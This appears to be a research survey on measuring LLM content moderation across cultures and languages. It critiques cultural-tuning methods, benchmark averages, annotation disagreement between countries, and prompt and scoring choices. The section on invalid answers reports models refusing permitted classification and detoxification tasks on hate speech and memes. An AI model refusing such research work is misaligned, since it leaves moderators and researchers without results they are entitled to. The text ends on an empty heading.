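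C-DIST can be high even when the adapters are alike. If all ten gave identical answers, each would tie for the best score on every culture's posts, and C-DIST would be 1. Qwen's C-DIST was 0.92 with survey data alone, but tuning had hardly changed its average F1, so its adapters may have been very similar.

#### Adding stories about social norms

Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers were too abstract, so they added NormAd, a collection of etiquette rules and short stories about everyday behaviour. In one story, Elena texts a friend to ask whether it is a good time to visit, then checks when she should leave. The reader must decide whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. With both survey answers and NormAd, Llama's C-DIST rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

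Most of this rise also appeared when adapters were tested on posts from cultures they were not trained for. In the published tables, the ratios for those tests average 0.72 with survey data alone and 0.80 with the norm stories. For adapters tested on their own culture's posts, the averages are 0.76 and 0.88 (slightly below the reported 0.89). Matching the adapter to the culture therefore added about 0.04 before the norm stories and 0.08 after. Even with the stories, Spanish was the only culture whose own adapter did best on its posts.

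#### One adapter for all ten cultures

The researchers also trained a single adapter on the survey answers from all ten cultures. With the instruction-tuned Llama, it averaged 0.346, compared with 0.280 for the separate adapters and 0.300 for the untuned model. On Bengali posts, it scored 0.303, compared with 0.235 for the Bengali adapter.

This result is hard to explain if the benefit comes from learning a particular culture's values. The published format for the survey examples doesn't name the culture, so the combined adapter seems to have learned from conflicting answers to the same questions. But it had far more training examples than any separate adapter, which may have helped it learn the answer format. In the original CultureLLM experiments, where the prompts named the culture, a combined GPT-3.5 model scored lower than the separate ones.

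### From survey answers to concrete judgments

Re³Culture, a dataset from October 2026, provides evidence on whether survey answers predict people's judgments about particular situations. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values, then answered questions about realistic situations and ranked the values behind each answer.

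The researchers used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that people's priorities change with the subject. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but ranked self-direction far above conformity in questions about personal life choices.

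People with different values can also reach the same conclusion. A participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first was concerned about accuracy and the second about public order and social harm. Knowing a culture's values is therefore not enough to predict which posts its members would want removed.

Yao and colleagues also criticise how the 2024 systems represent cultures. They cite CultureLLM as an example of reducing a culture to a single profile and CulturePark as an example of simulating its members. In their data, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 on their measure, almost as much as the average of 0.354 between cultures. Simulated people varied less than real ones and resembled adults under 45 more closely than older adults. Culturally fine-tuned models came closer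 to human answers when given a role to play, but random samples of a community's members still matched that community much better.

The study measures values, not moderation, so it doesn't provide F1 scores for models trained on the CultureLLM or CulturePark data. The simulations were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants personally valued. This difference may matter less for moderation than for other uses, because a moderator often needs to know the community's expectations.

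Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning a model on survey answers can improve its match with people's answers to a new question, but can also change which groups it matches worst. They asked three open models how important God is in life and compared the answers with those of 63 demographic groups in the United States, Slovakia and China. They then fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on other survey answers from the five groups it had matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups were now elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans. A platform that tuned a model to fit one community better could likewise make it worse for another.

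### The best reply for the method

Adilazuarda and colleagues arguably tested only the simplest form of cultural tuning, because they used CultureLLM's survey answers but not CulturePark's conversations, which also cover reasons, customs and social norms. The closest material in their experiments is the norm stories. Adding these to the survey answers raised the instruction-tuned Llama's F1 from 0.296 (0.280 in another of their tables) to 0.409, and the stories without the survey answers gave 0.384. Adding the stories reduced invalid answers by only about 2 percentage points, so better formatting probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

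A comparison by CulturePark's developers partly addresses the objection about clearer answers. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list ten reasons for each survey answer, without any conversation, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the lists. In Chinese, Korean and Turkish, the models trained on conversations scored higher than those trained on lists. Both kinds of training data express definite opinions, so the content of the conversations may have contributed to the higher scores. The developers report that CulturePark's data also improved Llama-2-70B in all eight cultures.

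The choice of models could also have hidden a benefit. An average F1 of about 0.30 is very low, and may be no better than giving every post the same label. A model that can barely do the task may be unable to use cultural knowledge.

But the norm stories did not help the two stronger models. Gemma scored 0.404 before any tuning and 0.400 after tuning on the survey answers and stories together, while Qwen fell from 0.491 to 0.477. The stories are also scarce for some cultures. The training set has 239 examples for Arabic but only 33 for Bengali and 27 for Korean.

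A platform would also have to compare cultural tuning with labelling a few hundred posts. In the study by Ghorbanpour and colleagues, that many labels were enough for encoders to outperform prompting. Labelling costs more than $6, but it trains the model directly on what local annotators consider harmful.

Researchers could test the cultural explanation more directly by fine-tuning two copies of a current model on CulturePark's conversations. One copy would learn the opinions of the culture whose posts it will judge, and the other would learn another culture's opinions in the same format. If the values themselves improve moderation, the first copy should score clearly higher on the first culture's posts.

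## Comparing F1 scores across cultures

CulturePark reports an average F1 of 0.69 for its Chinese model and 0.60 for its Arabic one. The two models were tested on different tasks, so these scores don't show that the method works better for Chinese culture than for Arabic culture. The Chinese score averages results for detecting social bias (0.530) and spam (0.854), while the Arabic score comes from tests for hate speech and offensive language. Without the spam test, the Chinese model would have the lower score.

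Scores like these can show which of several models does better on the same posts, but not which culture a model understands better, because the tasks, labels and annotators all differ between cultures.

### Different tests for each culture

CulturePark's developers used 41 test sets. The table groups them by the task names in the paper.

| Culture | Test sets | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5 | Hate speech (3), offensive language, vulgar language |
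| Bengali | 5 | Offensive language (2), hate speech, threats, bias |
| Chinese | 2 | Bias, spam |
| German | 5 | Hate speech (4), offensive language |
| Korean | 5 | Abuse (3), hate speech (2) |
| Portuguese | 5 | Offensive language (2), bias (2), abuse |
| Spanish | 9 | Offensive language (2), bias (2), abuse (2), hate speech, aggressiveness, stance |
| Turkish | 5 | Offensive language (3), abuse, spam |

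No task appears in all eight cultures, and the Arabic and Chinese models have none in common. The tests also differ in their number of labels. One of the Arabic hate-speech tests has seven, while most of the others have two. A program that always picks the same label can get a macro-F1 of almost 0.50 with two labels, but no more than 0.14 with seven.

Some of the 41 test sets overlap. Six of the nine Spanish tests draw on one collection of comments on immigration news, each using a different label. Two of the five German tests use the same 469 posts, which two experts labelled separately. Li and colleagues count each expert's labels as a test set, so these posts supply half of the German hate-speech tests. A model can match only one expert where the two disagree, so if they disagreed on a fifth of the posts, no model could average more than 90% accuracy over the two tests.

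The three Korean abuse tests come from English datasets. AbuseEval and the Waseem–Hovy dataset consist of English tweets, and the appendix describes the third, CADD, as English Reddit posts. Neither the CulturePark appendix nor the CultureLLM one mentions a translation into Korean. If the researchers used the original posts, most of the Korean tests measure how well a model labels English. If they translated the posts, the labels still come from people who read them in English. Either way, a high score on these tests isn't evidence that the model agrees with Koreans about what is abusive.

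This problem also affects the evidence against cultural tuning. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that a culture's own adapter rarely did best on that culture's posts, but they tested this on CultureLLM's datasets. A Korean adapter has no obvious advantage on English Reddit comments, so the choice of test data may explain part of the negative result.

The comparison models do not always suit the cultures either. In the CultureLLM paper, Li and colleagues use SeaLLM as a comparison for both China and Korea, although it was built for Southeast Asia, which includes neither. They report a Korean average of 0.499 for SeaLLM and 0.646 for their own Korean model. Because SeaLLM was made for another region, this gap is weak evidence that survey answers work better than regional pretraining.

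CulturePark's Chinese model also beats CultureLLM's on tests with the same two task names, with an average F1 of 0.692 against 0.547. About 85% of this lead comes from spam, where the scores are 0.854 and 0.606. On social bias, which is more clearly connected to cultural values, the lead is only about 0.04.

### Averages that don't match their rows

Two averages in CulturePark's main comparison table differ from the plain average of the scores beside them.

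| Model | First score | Second score | Printed average | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark, Arabic | Hate: 0.558 | Offensive: 0.735 | 0.602 | 0.647 |
| CultureBank, Arabic | Hate: 0.540 | Offensive: 0.642 | 0.591 | 0.591 |
| EEVE, Korean | Abuse: 0.364 | Hate: 0.437 | 0.560 | 0.401 |
| Synatra, Korean | Abuse: 0.390 | Hate: 0.465 | 0.428 | 0.428 |

CulturePark's Arabic figure is probably an average over datasets. Three Arabic datasets test for hate speech and one for offensive language, and (3 × 0.558 + 0.735) / 4 = 0.602. But the score for CultureBank, a rival model tuned on descriptions of cultures from social media, is a plain average of the two tasks. The table therefore shows CulturePark ahead by 1 point. Using the same method for both models would put it ahead by about 4 or 6 points, depending on the method.

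Weighting by dataset doesn't explain the figure for EEVE, a Korean language model, so the figure is probably a mistake. It makes EEVE appear to beat Synatra, another Korean model, by 13 points, when EEVE actually trails by about 3.

The paper's study of its data-preparation steps gives a third Arabic average, 0.514. This would fit if the average included the vulgar-language test and the model scored about 0.16 on it, in which case that one result lowered the Arabic average by 9 points.

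Untuned GPT-3.5's scores also show how much the choice of tests matters. Its Arabic average is 0.517 in the CultureLLM paper, which lists ten Arabic test sets, but 0.370 in the CulturePark paper, which lists five. A change in GPT-3.5 itself is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two papers report identical scores for it in Chinese and Portuguese.

CultureLLM's averages have problems too. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on one Chinese test and macro-F1 on the other 58, then normalised and averaged the results. The proportion of harmful posts varies even within a single culture. About 40% of the tweets in one Turkish dataset are offensive or vulgar, compared with 19% in another, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would have an offensive-class F1 of 0.57 on the first and 0.32 on the second.

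The paper's other errors matter less. It gives 16,250 Portuguese test posts, for example, although the listed datasets add up to 5,250. The Korean and Turkish counts are wrong too, but the overall total of 68,607 matches the datasets, so all three are probably typing mistakes.

### Language as a proxy for culture

Both papers define cultures by language. Their appendices acknowledge that language is only a part of culture, and give three reasons for using it anyway:

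- Cultural boundaries are fluid, so researchers can reasonably draw them by language, region or religion.
- Other studies of culture in language models also use language.
- Most test datasets identify only a language, so a researcher who wanted to test a Moroccan or Jordanian model would not find the benchmarks.

The last reason is a real constraint that kept the researchers from testing individual cultures, but it doesn't justify using an average over a language to represent a culture.

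The training and test data also come from different countries. The Arabic models are trained on Jordanian and Iraqi survey answers, but some of their test comments come from the audiences of international news organisations. The papers list Bangladesh as the territory for Bengali, but two of the Bengali tests use Indian Bengali comments.

A similar mismatch may explain why adding Wikipedia text to GPT-3.5's prompt hardly changed its scores. The Portuguese text describes Portugal, but all the Portuguese-language test posts are Brazilian. The Spanish text is mainly about Spain, while the survey answers come from Mexico and Argentina. The German text is about Germanic tribes and ends with the Roman historian Tacitus. Relevant cultural information might therefore still help.

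*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) objects to treating a language as a single culture, since people in more than 50 countries speak English. It acknowledges that nationality is also a rough measure of culture, because a country such as Singapore contains several ethnic groups.

Majority voting can hide the views of smaller groups. Suppose one in seven people in a country belongs to a minority, and five randomly chosen residents label each post. About 46% of posts will have no annotator from the minority, and minority annotators will outnumber the others on only about 2%. The "national" label for a post attacking that minority will therefore mostly reflect the opinions of people outside it.

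Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their models are mostly for high-resource cultures, because they couldn't find enough data to train and test models for other cultures. Their results are largely for languages such as German, Spanish and Chinese, and none is for a language with as little text as Tigrinya.

### Renamed labels

Even tests with the same name can measure different things. "Bias" in CulturePark covers at least four tasks:

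| Language | What the "bias" tests contain |
|---|---|
| Chinese | Social bias in dialogues |
| Bengali | Probably racism, the closest of the dataset's five labels |
| Portuguese | Homophobia in one test, misogyny in the other |
| Spanish | Stereotypes in one test, "improper" language in the other |

A model that recognises misogyny in Portuguese but not racism in Bengali would seem to understand bias better in Brazil than in Bangladesh.

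The developers also took posts labelled "insult" in a Brazilian dataset and reported them as a test of abuse. Their list of prompts includes a question about insults, so they may well have asked the model about insults and changed the name to "abuse" only in the results. A reader would still assume the score measures how well the model detects abuse in general.

If the prompt changes along with the name, the task changes too. In an invented set of 1,000 comments, 100 contain insults and another 50 contain threats but no insult. A model is asked to find abuse and correctly flags all 150. Scored against the insult labels, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/150 = 0.67, so its F1 is 0.80. The model made no errors on the task it was given, so the missing 20 points come entirely from scoring its abuse predictions against insult labels.

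### Fixed rules and annotators' own views

Labels also depend on what researchers ask annotators to do. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written rule, and researchers treat disagreement as an error that better training or clearer instructions could reduce. In descriptive annotation, annotators say whether they personally find a post offensive, so disagreement is part of the result.

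A platform enforcing one worldwide policy needs labels based on its rule, while a platform that wants to know which posts offend people in a particular country needs labels based on those people's opinions. Comparing F1 scores on a rule-based dataset from one country and an opinion-based dataset from another mixes differences in labelling with differences between cultures. A model would probably score higher on the rule-based dataset because its labels are more consistent, regardless of the model's knowledge of either culture.

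*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used both approaches on the same comments. Half the annotators received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and words meant to insult a particular person or group. The other half used their own idea of what is offensive. The main agreement figures combine the two halves, so they don't show how much the definition helped.

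### The same posts judged in different countries

Researchers can separate differences in judgement from differences between datasets by asking people in several countries to label the same posts. Lee and colleagues did this for CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 from an existing, mostly American collection and 150 each from Australia, the UK, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each of those countries and the US labelled each post as hateful or not, after reading a definition of hate speech and some examples. The majority view in each country became that country's label for the post.

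All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK. In one Singaporean comment, the writer complained that Malays had a "holier than thou" attitude. Most Australian and British annotators labelled the comment hateful, but most Singaporean annotators didn't.

Most of this disagreement between two countries' labels seems to be the ordinary disagreement between small groups of people, which would also occur within one country. To estimate how much small groups disagree, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five from the 25 annotations of each post. These groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only 2 points more than the average pair of countries, though 7 points more than Singapore and South Africa. The random groups mixed nationalities, so the comparison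 probably understates the effect of nationality somewhat.

Lee and colleagues also calculated F1 between countries, as if one country's labels were predictions of another's.

| Posts | Agreement between countries | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,580 | 79% | 0.76 |
| 980 from the mostly American collection | 80% | 0.80 |
| 600 from the other four countries | 76% | 0.68 |

A model that perfectly reproduced one country's labels would therefore have an average F1 of only 0.76 against another country's, and 0.68 on the posts from outside the US. A large gap in F1 can thus come entirely from countries labelling the same posts differently.

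CREHate also allows a fairer comparison of one model across countries. The table shows how accurately a November 2023 version of GPT-4 predicted each country's labels without being given any labelled examples. It also shows Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much a country's annotators agree with each other (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Country | Agreement among its annotators | GPT-4's accuracy |
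|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.462 | 80.6% |
| United Kingdom | 0.425 | 79.7% |
| Australia | 0.408 | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 0.351 | 78.0% |
| Singapore | 0.344 | 74.7% |

The posts and the task are the same in every row, so a harder dataset can't explain the 6-point gap between the US and Singapore. Noisier labels could, since Singaporean annotators agree less with one another. To check this, Lee and colleagues looked only at posts on which all five annotators in a country agreed. GPT-4's accuracy was 95.3% against the American labels and 87.1% against the Singaporean ones, so noise probably doesn't explain the gap. Naming Singapore in the prompt didn't close the gap, and accuracy against the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

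#### More regions, and memes

Davani and colleagues covered a wider range of countries but found much lower agreement. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 English comments. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between them. Annotators in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another 36% more than with annotators from other regions, while there was no difference in the region that includes China.

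The figures are low partly because of how the comments were chosen. Half were picked as the most likely to divide people, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Comments mentioning such groups caused the most disagreement between regions, which is a problem for hate-speech detection because it has to find attacks on those groups.

Region was not always the best way to group people. Davani and colleagues also grouped annotators by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Annotators in one of these groups agreed with each other more (0.18) than those in any region did, while those in another agreed less (0.07). A culture's average can therefore hide groups with different standards.

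Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese regions did not, so the differences between regions don't simply divide Western countries from the rest. As few as three people per region judged each comment, so one person could decide a region's label. All the participants also reported good English, so they may not be typical of people who post in Amharic or Bengali.

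*Multi3Hate* (2024), a study of hateful memes, gives some reasons why American and Indian labels differ. One meme relies on a stereotype about Asians that is offensive in the US but, according to an annotator, doesn't exist in India. Another could seem to mock an immigrant or a person of colour in the US, but not in India, where brown people are not a marginalised group. Other disagreements had no cultural cause. For example, one annotator would have labelled a disputed meme as not hateful in either country.

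### Missing knowledge

People can also give different labels because some don't know what a post refers to. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany, to judge Korean comments in English translation. Both marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. Korean annotators had not, because "collaborators" here refers to people who helped Japan's colonial government, and Koreans widely condemn them.

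The researchers then had GPT-4o search the web and write notes explaining such references, without indicating whether the comment was offensive. In a test on 12 comments, the accuracy of three non-Korean moderators rose from 22% to 61% when they received the notes, and GPT-4o's rose from 67% to 92%. The moderators' initial 22% is below chance, probably because they could answer "I don't know". They also judged the same 12 comments twice, so some of their improvement may come from more time to think.

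A larger test used 171 comments chosen because they required cultural understanding. Three copies of GPT-4o read each comment with its notes, and their answer was final if they all agreed. They agreed on 143 comments and were right on 112 of them. Three non-Korean moderators decided the other 28 by majority vote and got 21 right. The whole system was right on 133 of the 171 comments, or 78%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without notes.

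The notes added about 3 points of this gain, and the human moderators another 3 or 4. On the 28 disputed comments, the three copies of GPT-4o averaged about 54%, or 15 correct answers, so accuracy without the moderators would have been about (112 + 15) / 171 = 74%.

Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 89% for Korean annotators and 73% for non-Korean annotators, but these figures aren't comparable. The Korean annotators judged the whole dataset, and their votes helped determine the correct answers. The non-Korean annotators judged only the 28 comments on which GPT-4o had given inconsistent answers.

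A low score on Korean posts can therefore have at least two causes, which an average F1 for "Korean culture" doesn't distinguish. If the model doesn't recognise a reference, an explanation in the prompt may be enough. If it understands the post but applies a different standard from the one Koreans use, it needs a clearer rule or examples with Korean labels.

### A design that would allow comparison

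A study that compared moderation in Bengali and Tigrinya, for example, would need to keep as much as possible the same in both languages:

1. **Task and guidelines.** Annotators apply one written definition, and bilingual reviewers check that the translations cover the same kinds of post. If the study also asks for annotators' own views, it records them as a separate label.
2. **Sampling.** Posts come from the same platform and period and are chosen in the same way, for example at random, as in *HATEDAY*. Searching for slurs would make the test depend on how complete each language's list was.
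3. **Annotators.** The same number of local people judge each post, including members of the groups that hateful posts target. The researchers publish every individual label, so that others can see when a majority has outvoted the targeted group.
4. **Prevalence.** Random samples will contain different shares of hateful posts. The researchers report recall and the false-positive rate for each language, then calculate F1 at the same prevalence for both.
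5. **Shared posts.** Both groups of annotators also judge some of the same posts in translation. This shows how far their standards differ when the content doesn't, though only for posts whose meaning survives translation.

The researchers would then run the same models in both languages and compare them within each dataset. It also helps to score people in the same way, by comparing one local annotator's labels with the majority view of the others. Here are some invented results, all at the same prevalence:

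| F1 on the hateful class | Bengali | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| One local annotator against the others | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prompted model | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The trained classifier has a higher F1 in Bengali than in Tigrinya, but it is 6 points behind the human score in Bengali and only 2 points behind in Tigrinya. Training adds 8 points over prompting in Bengali and 10 in Tigrinya. These differences are easier to interpret than the scores, because a difficult or inconsistently labelled dataset affects every score in its column.

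Small differences between languages would still be hard to detect. Anglin's 5-point margin of error on recall requires 320 hateful posts per language. With samples of that size, the difference in recall between two languages would have a margin of error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A paired test can't reduce this margin, because the Bengali and Tigrinya samples contain different posts.

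## Prompts, invalid answers and choice of model

A prompted model's F1 on the same posts and labels can change by 20 points or more, depending on which model researchers use, what the prompt tells it and how they score answers that aren't valid labels. These choices can matter more than whether the model is prompted or trained.

### Scoring invalid answers

A trained classifier always returns one of its labels, but a prompted model may refuse, discuss the post without classifying it, or reach its output limit before giving a label.

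Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, 200 of them hateful. A model gives invalid answers for 40 hateful and 160 harmless posts. Among the rest, it catches 120 hateful posts, misses 40 and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones. Its F1 score depends on how the scoring program counts the 200 invalid answers.

| Rule for invalid answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 120/200 = 0.60 | 120/160 = 0.75 | 0.67 |
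| Count them as "not hateful" | 120/200 = 0.60 | 120/200 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Count them as "hateful" | 160/400 = 0.40 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Count every one as an error | 120/360 = 0.33 | 120/200 = 0.60 | 0.43 |

The best scoring rule for a platform is the one that matches what it does when the model gives no answer. F1 is 0.60 if the platform leaves the post up and 0.53 if it hides the post. If it sends the post to a human reviewer, 0.67 is a fair score for the decisions the model made, but reviewers still have to judge a fifth of all posts. The last rule, which counts every missing answer as wrong, gives a worst case that no platform would see in practice. Among the posts without an answer, the platform would have to leave up all the hateful ones and remove all the harmless ones.

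Dropping invalid answers is most misleading when they are concentrated in one kind of post. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how often nine models refused to rewrite English hate speech without the toxicity. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and were highest on a dataset with many names of social groups. Classification is a different task, but if models refuse it for the same reason, dropping the refusals would remove attacks on minorities from the test.

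Sometimes readers can't tell how a study scored invalid answers. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), a test on English memes, the model refused 144 of 487 items. The scores and the published counts are both described as excluding refusals, which would leave 343 items, but the counts add up to 487.

Researchers can also prevent invalid answers by restricting a model's output to permitted labels. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) used software to do this in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* because Mistral-7B refused so often. This makes every answer valid, but a forced label may be little better than a guess. Newer models given a clear prompt can produce very few invalid answers. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five models for a one-word verdict on Urdu posts and had to exclude fewer than 0.5% of the results.

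### Prompt language and translation

The instruction can be in English or in the language of the posts. Adl Zarabi and colleagues wrote theirs in Danish, while Kara-Isitt and colleagues used English instructions for Urdu posts. Neither group tried both, so their results don't show which works better.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. The basic Danish prompt asks whether a text is "hadefuld tale" (hateful speech), but the dataset counts any post with profanity as offensive. A model that correctly answers "no" to a harmless post with a swear word is therefore marked wrong.

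Translating posts into English changes many of the labels that models give them. Kara-Isitt and colleagues had each model label a post in its original form as "hate", "offensive" or "normal", translate it, and then label the translation.

| Model | Label changed after translation | "Normal" in the original, harmful in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
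| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The researchers treat the last column as harm that the models missed in Urdu. But they measured how often the two labels differ without checking which one agrees better with human annotators, so some translations may have made harmless posts sound worse. Most of the changes were instead between "hate" and "offensive", or from harmful in the original to "normal" in English. All five models also labelled 1,216 posts "normal" that annotators had marked as hate. Nobody has yet checked whether the models or the annotators were wrong.

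The choice of translator also affects the labels. In a sample of 125 posts, Google's translations changed 12–15% of the labels, while those by NLLB, an open translation model, changed 19–25%. Labels changed least often for Roman Urdu and for posts mixing it with English, though the study had only one dataset of each.

Some studies translate every post before the model judges it. Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025), in *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, translated Bengali, Hindi and German posts because Llama-2-7B couldn't understand those languages well enough. *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection Using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (2025) did the same for Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and other languages, and warns that translation quality may vary by language. Scores from these studies therefore measure the translator and the model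 together. A literal translation can also turn a local slur into a neutral word.

### Definitions and step-by-step reasoning

Adding a definition of hate to the prompt doesn't reliably help the model match the annotators' judgments. Melis and colleagues built definitions from 14 elements, such as the target and the possible consequences of hate, and tested them with three small models on three English datasets. More detailed definitions sometimes reduced missed hate and sometimes reduced false alarms, depending on the model and dataset. Prome and colleagues found that a definition raised F1 by about 7% on average. However, one passage in their paper describes fine-tuning Llama-2 on 500 posts, so these scores may not be zero-shot.

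In the Danish study, the definition came from the dataset's own annotation guidelines. On the natural mix of posts, using it instead of a plain question raised Gemma's F1 from 0.32 to 0.35 but lowered the scores of the other three models. With the definition in the prompt, Mistral flagged almost every post and caught 91% of the offensive ones, while Qwen flagged almost none and caught 7%.

Some zero-shot scores are low partly because the prompt leaves out rules the annotators had. Edman and colleagues omitted definitions and guidelines because they weren't available for many of their datasets, and they describe their prompt as unoptimised. They expect the prompt's wording to matter much less for a fine-tuned model, which has learned the task from labelled posts.

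These studies don't show how much step-by-step reasoning helps with moderation in lower-resource languages, because none tests it properly. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so reasoning can only affect the verdict if the model writes it before the verdict. The Danish "chain-of-thought" prompt asks for the verdict and then an explanation, as Adl Zarabi and colleagues acknowledge. The step-by-step prompts of Ghorbanpour and colleagues allow only a yes or no answer. Many newer models reason before they answer, but Edman and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini only at its default reasoning effort.

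### Examples in the prompt

The abstract of *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, a Roman Urdu study from November 2026, misreports a result for few-shot prompting. It states that examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.56 to 0.67. According to the results, 0.67 is the zero-shot score of GPT-3.5, the only model given written instructions. The 0.56 comes from Zubair and colleagues, who describe no prompt. The reported gain from examples is therefore a difference between two models.

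The real gain is larger, since GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.67 to 0.86 when the prompt included five toxic and five harmless examples. These scores are consistent with macro-F1. Together with the reported accuracy and recall, they imply that the examples made the model more cautious about flagging comments. The share of toxic comments it caught fell from about 95% to 88%, while the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged fell from about 33% to 8%.

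The test is flawed because the researchers took the ten examples from the same batch of 100 comments that they then scored. An average batch has 18 toxic comments, so the researchers had already given the model the correct labels for more than a quarter of these. If the model copied all ten labels, excluding those ten comments would lower the score by about 4 points, to roughly 0.82.

On Roman Urdu, Mistral-7B scored 0.94 after LoRA tuning, 38 points above its untuned score but only 8 above few-shot GPT-3.5, which is much older than today's best models. The comparison is approximate because GPT-3.5 was tested on the whole dataset and Mistral on only a fifth of it. The study also covers prompt tuning, which is a form of training despite its name. With 128 labelled comments, it gave multilingual BERT an F1 of 0.69, not the 0.87 reported in the abstract.

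Examples are less useful elsewhere. Eight handwritten examples improved the untuned Danish models in 65% of cases, and Prome and colleagues found that 4 to 16 examples made little difference. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead selected examples similar to each English post. This method requires a pool of labelled posts, which a platform could also use to train a classifier.

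### Context from outside the post

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic, 2025) tests how context affects toxicity detection in 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments, 1,500 each in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. The models first judged each comment alone, then with a short description of the video. About 51% of the comments were toxic. The last column of the table gives F1 recalculated for a platform where 5% of comments are toxic, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate. In each cell, the first figure is without context and the second is with it.

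| Model | Recall | Harmless comments flagged | F1, 51% toxic | F1, 5% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 0.65, 0.79 | 15%, 21% | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 0.52, 0.63 | 4%, 8% | 0.67, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 0.60, 0.79 | 9%, 14% | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.58, 0.69 | 4%, 5% | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.53 |

Adding context about the video to the prompt raised every model's F1 by 7 to 11 points on the test data. Every model missed the insult in the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the prompt included the information that the video showed a politician struggling in an interview. But context also caused false positives. Under a football video, one commenter joked that a player deserved veteran status for a foul, and two models flagged the joke only when the prompt included the video's description.

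At 5% prevalence, these extra false alarms cancel most of the benefit, and only GPT-4.1 still improves. A platform would also need an automatic way to write the descriptions, which the researchers wrote by hand after labelling comments on videos they knew. The 4,500 comments come from only 15 videos, so the scores are less certain than they would be for 4,500 independent comments. If the models' successes on comments under the same video had a correlation of 0.01, the sample would be equivalent to about 1,100 independent comments under Anglin's correction.

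### Choosing the best of many prompts

The Danish results show how much the choice of prompt can matter. The table summarises each untuned model's F1 on offensive posts across the 11 prompts, using the natural mix and the smaller test set.

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
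| Qwen2-7B | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The best fine-tuned BERT scores 0.39, which is higher than every prompted model's median score across prompts but lower than three models' scores with their best prompts, so which approach appears better depends on the choice of prompt.

When many prompts are tested, the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose 11 prompts all have a true F1 of 0.40, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors were independent, the highest score would average about 0.48, or 1.6 standard deviations above the true value. The errors are partly shared because all the prompts are tested on the same posts. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest score would average nearly 0.46. The winning prompt's expected score on new posts would be 0.40.

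Some of the differences between prompts in Danish are too large to be luck, so it is worth choosing a prompt carefully. However, it is a mistake to report the best prompt's score on the same posts used to choose it. On the larger Danish test set, Gemma had the best result instead of Qwen. The models tested on Danish also chose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could score differently if repeated.

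Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of labelled posts and reporting its score on another. They can also report the average over several prompts, as *AfriHate* does. A platform with no labelled posts should expect a score closer to the median than to the best.

### A label without a score

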